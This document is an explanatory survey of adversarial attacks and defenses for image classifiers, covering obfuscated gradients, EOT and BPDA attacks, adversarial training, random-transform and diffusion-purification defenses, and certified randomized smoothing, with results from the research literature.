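EOT only has to sample a few new patterns at each step, not all 12,528. With it, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% without changing any pixel by more than 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They tested on 1,000 images, most of which the network normally gets right, so the classifier must have been wrong on several thousand random patterns in a row. The survival rate of these attacks under the defender's own distribution must therefore be very close to 100%. The attack on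 a fixed set of patterns had failed for the same reason as the cat picture optimized for five fixed zooms.

Stochastic activation pruning moves the randomness inside the network. At each layer, it sets some neurons to zero, with odds that depend on how active each one is, and scales up the others to compensate. Its designers tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step, using one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step. They also had to fix a numerical fault, a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 9% with a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% with 0.031. The randomness made each step of the attack take about ten times as much computation, but they detected no other benefit from it.

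### Long computations

Some defenses are differentiable in principle but pass the image through so many steps that the gradient becomes unusable. By the chain rule, the gradient through a long computation is a product of one factor per step. If each of 1,000 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.99, it shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size (a vanishing gradient). If each step multiplies it by 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold (an exploding gradient).

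PixelDefend has this problem. It uses a generative model, a network that has learned which images are probable, to purify each input by replacing it with a more probable image nearby before classifying it. (Later defenses do something similar with diffusion models.) Adversarial images are assumed to be improbable, so moving toward probable ones should undo the attack. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031, and dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 9% using BPDA, which uses a stand-in for the gradient of the purification step instead of computing it.

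Their other answer to long computations is reparameterization, which means searching over a different set of variables. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Writing the image as x = h(z) gives

f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

and the long computation drops out. The attacker can now follow gradients with respect to z, at the price of considering only images that h can produce.

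They tried this on Defense-GAN, which defends a classifier of handwritten digits. It has a generator G, a network that turns a short vector of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an input, the defense looks for the z whose picture G(z) comes closest to it, then classifies that picture instead. The natural choice for h is therefore the generator itself, and the attacker minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

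where the first term keeps the picture close to the original x, the second is small when the classifier gets it wrong, and c sets the balance between them. This worked on every image they tried, in under a minute each. The average distortion was 0.0027, against 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. Adversarial images therefore exist even among those that the generator can draw, and restricting the classifier to such images cannot be enough to protect it.

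However, the attack did not work on the actual Defense-GAN, because it assumes that the defense will exactly reproduce any picture the generator can produce. In practice, the defense searches by gradient descent from random starting points and ends up with a slightly different picture, which the classifier often labels correctly. The adversarial pictures are in a sense fragile, and the defense's imprecision disrupts them. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

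This is the partial break in their count. It's hard to know how much protection the 55% represents, because a stronger attack might lower it, and better optimization by the defender would only bring the system closer to the idealized version, which they broke completely. The designers had not shown that the method works on anything as difficult as CIFAR-10.

### Why adversarial training held up

The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks. Some designers combined their defense with adversarial training, but the first seven figures are for the defense alone.

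| Defense | Images | What made the search fail | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Discrete codes | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Nearest-neighbor calculation | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Non-differentiable steps and randomness | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
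| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues broke the detector in the second row without any special gradient technique. The detector measures how an input's distances to its neighbors are distributed, on the theory that adversarial images have an unusual distribution. Its designers, who meant it more as a research tool than a defense, had tried an adaptive attack that never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and searched for images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The unusual distribution was apparently a property of low-confidence attacks.

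Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, is the main survivor. The method consists of attacking the network during training and teaching it the correct answers. Formally, it looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where δ ranges over all changes within the limit ε. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images that PGD finds.

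Unlike the other seven defenses, adversarial training tries to move the classifier's mistakes out of the allowed set. Rounding, resizing and purification leave the mistakes more or less where they were and make it harder to compute a path to them. Adversarial training does nothing to the input, so it doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. It also needs usable gradients, because the defender runs the attack at every training step and learns little from a search that fails.

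Thermometer encoding's designers trained a version adversarially, using their own attack on the discrete codes, and reported 80% accuracy. Against BPDA, its accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without any encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a better search. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier neither helped nor hurt.

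A network with 47% accuracy under attack is not secure, since it misclassifies more than half of the attacked images, and there is no proof that a better attack wouldn't lower the figure. Athalye and colleagues found that their attacks made some progress in the normal way, without getting stuck, and gave no reason to doubt the published claims. They also noted that training against one kind of change, such as small changes to every pixel, gives only limited protection against others. The claims for cascade adversarial training, a variant that uses cheaper attacks and examples from a previously trained model, held up mainly because they were so modest. Its designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

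### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspect that the search has failed. These results never, or almost never, occur when the attacks are working properly.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, images made on another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had lowered it only to 80%.
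3. Attacks without any limit on the size of the change don't always succeed. As *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, an attacker with enough room can turn every pixel to the same gray, leaving nothing to classify. The designers of Defense-GAN set no limit in their own white-box attack, yet it fooled their weakest model only 30% of the time.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient-based search doesn't. A tester can check this by trying 100,000 or so random points within the limit.
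5. Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate. A larger set of allowed images contains everything in the smaller one.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but designers of randomized defenses began to use it as a test. If a defense passed, the designers concluded that its robustness was real.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection. This defense adds Gaussian noise inside the network, learns how much to add, and combines this with adversarial training. According to its designers, it showed none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy was 50.9% without noise and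 60.6% with noise in the network's weights. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, as in EOT, accuracy with noise fell to 44.5%, lower than without it.

The pattern was the same in all ten versions of this network tested, and in six versions of a vision transformer, a quite different type of network. The clean result on the checklist comes from the original designers' experiments, while the EOT result comes from newly trained networks. However, at least the first sign on the checklist was missing from the new networks too, since one-step attacks were weaker than iterative ones. The noisy network was also more accurate than the plain one on clean images (82.0% against 78.1%), so the noise may have weakened the adversarial training and traded some robustness for ordinary accuracy.

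The checklist misses such cases because randomness can weaken an iterative attack without breaking it. PGD with one draw per step made slower progress against the noisy network than it could have, but it still beat the one-step attack and would presumably have done better with a higher limit. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, though they concede that this may not catch everything either. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler way for gradient attacks to overestimate robustness, which falls outside the definition of obfuscated gradients.

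Software can help check for gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents an automated tester that flagged masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be between 64% and nearly 100%, and new cases are presumably harder to catch than known ones.

### Automated attacks and current records

Most researchers now measure the robustness of image classifiers with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of them use gradients. The fourth, Square, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. Because Square doesn't use gradients, it often exposes defenses that merely hide them. But Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a way to evade all of AutoAttack, more or less by accident.

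One defense places a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trains only that network, very briefly, on adversarial examples. The combined system contains no rounding, no randomness and no unusually long computation, and it includes a connection that carries the input straight to the output, which normally helps gradients flow. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, one such system was 91% accurate without an attack and 88% accurate under PGD. Square cut its accuracy to 1%, and BPDA with the identity function cut it to 0%, since the front network hardly changes the image.

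Boytsov and his coauthors then trained three of these systems and had the defender pick one at random for each query. The randomness disrupted Square, which relies on comparing one answer with the next, and accuracy under it rose to 74%. BPDA still brought accuracy down to 3%. In the most extreme case, where the underlying classifiers had received mild adversarial training, the randomized defense scored 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks (with EOT) and Square combined. When they instead built the attack on the classifier alone and passed the result through the full system, accuracy was 18.2%. Masking had stopped the gradient attacks, and randomness had stopped Square, which would otherwise have exposed the masking.

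RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack but does not accept randomized models, which rules out this trick. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analyzed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 has 75.28% accuracy under attacks limited to 8/255, compared with 47% for the method of Mądry and colleagues at the same limit. The best figures are 44.78% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% for ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255. The newest entry dates from 2024.

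These gains come with lower accuracy on clean images. For CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The record-holding model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

The record-holding model also masks its gradients, at least a little. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the previous best model, which had 73.71%, and added an operation at many points inside it. The operation replaces an internal value with its average over the training images whenever the two are close. The derivative there is zero, as with rounding, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient. To check whether the improvement was real, they ran further tests on a smaller network. Accuracy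 rose from 57.4% to 60.3% under Square. Under an adaptive attack that avoids changing values the operation would erase, it rose from 51.6% to 53.6%, a slightly smaller gain than under ordinary PGD.

These tests support a real but small improvement. They would be more convincing if the adaptive attack had used BPDA, the standard way to attack this kind of operation, and had been run on the record holder. These gaps matter little, though, because even if masking accounted for the entire gain, the adversarially trained model underneath would keep its 73.71%. When Amini and colleagues added the operation to a network without adversarial training, accuracy at the standard limit stayed at almost zero.

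*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomized defense that does not use adversarial training, compared with 71.29% for the best earlier randomized defense under the same test. That would put it above everything on the leaderboard. The test was the randomized version of AutoAttack with 20 gradient samples per step. This handles randomness properly but includes only gradient attacks. The random trio that Boytsov and colleagues built scored 90.8% on a similar test that also included Square, but 18.2% against an attack designed for it. The 76.63% is therefore best read as an upper bound on the defense's robustness. How much lower the true figure is depends on what a search designed for this defense can find.

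## Random transformations and purification: the conflict between disruption and accuracy

The attacks described so far mostly beat one defense at a time, so a better transformation might still withstand attack. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that the problem is general. They challenge the second premise, that a defender can disrupt attacks while sparing ordinary inputs.

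Let F be a classifier that returns a label, and let t_θ be a transformation with random settings θ, such as the angle of a rotation. The defended classifier computes F(t_θ(x)). It is invariant to the transformation if

F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every input x.

A defender wants this for ordinary pictures, because then the transformation does not reduce accuracy. But the equation also applies to attack inputs. If x′ fools F, it fools the defended system under every θ, so its survival rate is 100%.

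Strong transformations initially reduce accuracy, and defenders usually recover it by fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images, which teaches it to be invariant to the transformations. Because the fine-tuning uses only ordinary images and no attacks, the classifier could in principle become invariant on ordinary images while staying sensitive on attacks, and these defenses depend on that difference. Gao and colleagues prove that the difference disappears in one simple case, then look for the same effect in real networks.

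### The trade-off in one dimension

In the simple case, each input is a single number x. Half the inputs come from a normal distribution centered on −1 and half from one centered on +1, both with standard deviation 1, and the classifier has to tell which distribution x came from. Without a defense, the best rule is to classify by the sign of x. The attacker can shift x by up to 1.

The defender adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to each input, which shifts and scatters the inputs. To regain accuracy, the defender can move the classifier's threshold k from 0 to 1, which represents fine-tuning, and then take a majority vote over many draws. Gao and colleagues define robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack.

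| Stage | Accuracy | Robustness | Correct with and without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Threshold moved to 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

They measure invariance as the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers agree. They prove that as k approaches 1, invariance and accuracy strictly increase while robustness strictly decreases. The vote then removes the remaining difference between the two classifiers.

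The last column is the product of the other two, and it stays constant, so the noise protects no additional inputs overall. It raises the robustness figure only by causing mistakes on ordinary inputs, which are then excluded from the count. Against a weaker attacker, who can shift x by only 0.5, the noise is harmful. It lowers the last column from 69% to 61%, and moving the threshold raises it only to 64%.

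The theorem, however, applies only to this particular noise, an attacker with a budget of exactly 1, and a classifier that can only move a single threshold. Such a classifier has none of the thin pockets of error where noise and voting help most. The proof therefore doesn't cover the case that defenders are counting on, and evidence for the argument has to come from experiments.

In one of these, Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and attacked the classifier before and after fine-tuning it on noisy images. They tried to make it output one chosen wrong label, using 100 steps of PGD with 20 noise draws per step and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

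| Noise (standard deviation) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning restored accuracy at every noise level, but it also made the attack more successful. The attack's lower success before fine-tuning is weak evidence of robustness, since guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy and an attacker can't easily steer a classifier that barely responds to its input. The figures after fine-tuning are more informative, and they are more favorable to the defender than the theorem is. Heavier noise still reduced the attack's success from 63% to 12%, though it also lowered accuracy by 27 points. These figures probably overstate the defense's strength, because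 an attacker who would accept any wrong label has an easier task.

Varied transformations did worse than noise. Gao and colleagues combined up to six of them, including blurring and swirling, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning brought accuracy above 90%, but it also brought the attack's success rate close to 100%.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Those six transformations came from a much larger defense, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes BaRT as picking a random set of transformations, such as JPEG compression, zooming and color changes, and applying them in random order with random settings. Raff and colleagues tested it against EOT and BPDA combined, and reported that its accuracy under attack was 24 times that of earlier defenses.

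Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, traced much of this to the attack's poor approximations of the transformations. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used its gradients in the attack. Each output pixel of that network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it couldn't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther in an image 224 pixels wide.

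Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Accuracy was 88% without an attack and 52% under an attack like the original, which used trained networks as stand-ins for the transformations. It fell to 36% when they replaced those networks with the identity function, the crudest stand-in, and to 25% when they used exact gradients wherever these existed.

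They then built the best defense of this type they could, with 33 differentiable transformations and automatically tuned settings. It was 89.0% accurate on ordinary images and 70.8% under a standard EOT attack. The attacker had exact gradients this time, so the remaining obstacle was their variance.

If the gradient from a single random draw has standard deviation σ, EOT's average over n draws has a standard deviation of σ/√n. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a noisy estimate often moves the pixel the wrong way. Suppose the true average is a tenth of σ and the noise is Gaussian. One draw then gives the right sign 54% of the time, ten draws 62%, and a hundred draws 84%.

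More steps can substitute for more draws. For a smooth convex problem, a standard result puts the error after T steps at the order of

1/T + σ/√(nT)

The second term depends only on nT, the total number of gradients computed. Neural networks aren't convex, but Gao and colleagues found much the same when they reran old attacks with a single draw per step. Random resizing and padding failed on every image after 200 gradients, compared with the 30,000 used in the original EOT attack. Because the attack draws a new transformation at each step, it averages over the randomness across steps. Extra draws per step helped only against heavier randomness. With Gaussian noise of 0.5 on ImageNet and a budget of 1,000 gradients, 100 steps of ten draws succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

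The attacker can also lower σ itself. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, and used a simpler loss, the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct one. They gave more weight to the part of the gradient that varied least between draws, and added momentum, which carries over information from earlier steps. Together, these changes cut accuracy on Imagenette from 70.8% to 6.3%. Momentum without the new loss cut it only to 23%, and the other changes without momentum cut it only to 51%.

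That attack needed more than 1,000 steps before it leveled off, so stopping early would have overestimated the defense. Using too few draws can cause the same error. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends using enough to approximate the defense's average answer, and puts the usual number at 10 to 30. On CIFAR-10 the improved attack gained much less, lowering accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%. AutoAttack, combined with EOT, left accuracy at 85.5% on Imagenette. AutoAttack is poorly suited to testing random defenses because it usually stops at the first misclassification, which may depend on one lucky draw.

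### Diffusion purification

Purification offers a possible way out of the trade-off: the defender disturbs the picture enough to break the attack, then repairs the damage. PixelDefend's successors use diffusion models, which are much better at producing natural images. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise a little at a time, and it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed starting partway instead, from a noisy copy of the input. Their method, DiffPure, computes

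x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and α sets how much of the picture remains. The model then removes the noise step by step, adding a little fresh randomness as it goes. For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation about five times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. This is a statement about populations of images, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular attack fails. They also bound the distance between the purified picture and the clean original:

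distance ≤ size of the attack + terms that grow with the noise

The bound is lowest when the defender adds no noise, so it can explain why too much noise hurts accuracy but not why a moderate amount would help. The case for moderate noise is empirical and depends on how well the tester can attack the whole system.

Computing the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, because the chain rule normally requires storing each step's intermediate results, and each step is a pass through a large network. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same amount of memory for any number of steps. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

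With those gradients, they reported 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, they reported 40.9% compared with 37.9%. The same purifier also worked against unseen kinds of attack, where adversarial training tends to do badly.

Gao and colleagues suspected that these figures were too high. In their terms, noising reduces invariance and denoising restores it, so with a perfect denoiser the attacker would in effect be attacking the original classifier. This argument isn't conclusive, because a purifier might restore ordinary images exactly and still turn attacked images back into clean ones. They couldn't test their suspicion because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

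Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced the memory needed to compute gradients through the defense. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed gradients through a shortened process and tested the resulting images on the full defense. Twenty steps was the most that fit in 40 GB of memory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the shortened process. Under AutoAttack, it was 63.6% even with the shortened-process gradients.

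Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP, a related purifier, come closest to measuring Gao and colleagues' trade-off directly. GDMP guides the denoising to keep the purified image close to the input and so preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared GDMP without guidance to GDMP guided by two measures of closeness, squared pixel differences and structural similarity.

| Guidance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with better gradients |
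|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel differences | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Versions of the purifier that preserved ordinary pictures more faithfully also preserved more of the attack. Testing with BPDA did not reveal this at all, so a designer who relied on it would have chosen the least robust version for its high accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation for BPDA's failure: diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so the identity function approximates them poorly. It approximates blurring and JPEG compression much better.

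Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from the attacker's uncertainty about the random draws. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers against an attacker who knows the draws, and concludes that they have little ability to remove the attack itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purification rarely restores the original picture and more often smooths the attack into something else. If so, diffusion purification resembles BaRT more than its name suggests, and an attack that averages better over the draws should keep lowering its accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) found the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its own attack gets the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results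 instead of storing them, and uses many more draws.

### Better purifiers and joint training

Defenders have tried to find a better balance between disruption and accuracy. *NADD* (2026) argues that designers of purifiers use too little noise because they want to preserve ordinary images, and it proposes amplifying the noise. Lee and Kim had found a limit to this approach in DiffPure's basic design, where adding noise first raised accuracy under attack and then lowered it, while accuracy on ordinary images fell steadily.

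Voting over several purified copies helps recover accuracy on ordinary inputs. At a high noise level, voting over 40 copies raised that accuracy by 8.2 points but left accuracy under attack about the same. In the one-dimensional model, voting also restores accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the share of inputs classified correctly both with and without the attack stays at 50%.

Lee and Kim's own defense purifies each image eight times, with less noise in the early rounds than in the later ones, and combines ten such runs. It kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attack, 9 points more than DiffPure, while an adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 66.0%. On ImageNet the defense kept 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training, but the attack on the defense ran for only 20 steps there instead of 200.

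Lee and Kim found that putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it less accurate under attack. One such classifier had 69.0% accuracy under attack by itself, 58.2% behind a purifier with moderate noise and 53.0% behind one with more noise. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, reported that the combination offered the benefits of both defenses.

Learned preprocessors had already shown this problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that several made robust classifiers easier to attack. The preprocessor is also a neural network that an attacker can target. In one test, preprocessing more than doubled the average distance between the adversarial and clean images, from 7.5 to 18.7.

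Zhou and colleagues blamed the loss of robustness on the preprocessor's training data. Designers usually train a preprocessor on attacks made against the classifier alone, and those attacks never exploit the preprocessor. Zhou and colleagues instead trained it on attacks against the complete system, keeping the classifier fixed. This recovered only some of the lost robustness, so they also trained the preprocessor to keep the classifier's internal response to attacked images close to its response to clean ones. They report that the combined method reduces the loss of robustness across different classifiers.

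The classifier can also be trained on such attacks. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) averaged a network's outputs over a fixed set of crops and trained it on attacks that worked against all of them at once. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 93.2% with ordinary adversarial training to 95.7%. Training on attacks against one crop at a time gave only 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised accuracy from 49.7% to 54.4% under a weak seven-step attack. Noisy gradients can't explain these gains, because the crops were fixed.

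Adversarial training takes much more computation with random transformations, because the attack used in training has to be strong. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their version of BaRT on 50-step attacks, far fewer than the 1,000 or more steps their attack needed to level off. Accuracy under the full attack rose from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. Adversarial training without any transformation gave 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette.

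### What the best attacks leave

At the standard limit on CIFAR-10, then, classifiers with diffusion purifiers are still right roughly half the time under the attacks that Lee and Kim ran. An undefended classifier is never right under attack, but adversarial training does much better than purification with the same architecture. Purifiers can lose all of their remaining accuracy under a different threat model. DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, makes smooth, broad changes to a picture and limits how different the picture looks, instead of how much each pixel changes. Purifiers find such changes hard to remove because they resemble natural variation. According to *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduces the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. TARO is itself a purifier, and its own designers report that it holds up considerably better, including against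 attacks transferred from DiffPure. But DiffBreak predates TARO, so it may not be the best attack on it.

Simple transformations are also being used again to defend AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on 60 pages from a simulated web shop with visible alterations. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defense, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% and added noise kept it at 39.6%, while the defenses lowered accuracy on ordinary pages by about 3 points. When the attacker optimized through the defense, accuracy dropped to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively. The attack averaged only two noise draws per step, so an attacker who averaged more could probably lower the accuracy with added noise further.

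Purification still works against attackers who ignore it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure restores much of an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on images that AutoAttack made against the classifier alone. Gao and colleagues write that random transformations hinder an attacker who can see only the system's answers and can make only a few queries, since the randomness makes it hard to tell whether a change helped. An attacker with more queries may be able to infer the transformations and average over them on a copy of the system.

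## Noise with a proof: certified smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, much like the region vote that He and colleagues defeated. Unlike that vote, it comes with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof does not depend on how attackers search or how fragile their inputs are, so a better search cannot invalidate it.

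### From vote shares to a radius

Let f be any classifier, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give for a noisy copy of x. Suppose that class has probability at least p_A, and no other class has probability above p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

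R = (s/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Two other groups had already proved guarantees of this kind, but with smaller radii.

The proof rests on overlap. An attacker who changes x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with s, the old and new clouds mostly cover the same points, so f has to return a similar mix of answers for both. To find out how much the mix can change, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst classifier consistent with the known vote share. With two classes, it turns out to be the linear classifier from the toy example, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. The boundary lies s · Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, so after a change of length d the original class still gets a share of

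Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/s )

This stays above one half as long as d is less than s · Φ⁻¹(p_A), and that bound equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. Any other classifier with the same vote share at x does at least as well.

If s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attack of length 0.3 could at worst lower the winning share from 90% to 75%. An attack would need a length of at least 0.64 to lower it to 50%.

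As in the toy example, voting still doesn't help an image that has already crossed a flat boundary, but the certificate gives a minimum distance between the clean image and any such image. Cao and Gong measured how attack images behaved under noise, and their result held only for the attacks they had. For a certificate, the defender measures how the clean image behaves under noise, which requires no attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the size of the change, not on the model's architecture. Even an attacker who knows everything about the defense and averages perfectly over the noise can't change the answer within the radius.

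Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares, because for any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same shares would give a different answer.

### Why the base classifier has to tolerate noise

The theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. For the answer to be right, f has to classify very noisy pictures correctly. At s = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 color photograph has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius in the example. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it destroys detail, which lowers the share.

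The usual measure is certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The table shows this measure for ImageNet. A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel value by 255, a hundred by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
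| Training on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on its worst errors (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The second row uses the approach of *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), which, like DiffPure, puts an off-the-shelf diffusion model in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. But the theorem allows f to be any function, including a random one, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f. If the denoiser makes mistakes, the vote share drops and the radius shrinks, but the guarantee remains valid.

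The third row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). They found that the denoiser misjudges the noise and produces pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. They therefore searched for the noise that misled the classifier most after denoising, and trained the classifier on the results. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, which gives each figure a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so part of the improvement over the second row may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the same method certified 62.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% for the 2019 method.

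### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. They then set p_B to one minus that bound. If the network assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the winning class, the bound is about 0.897, and the radius in the example drops only from 0.64 to 0.63. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

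Certifying a large radius takes many copies, even when every copy gets the same answer. A unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 2.46s with 1,000 copies, 3.20s with 10,000 and 3.81s with 100,000.

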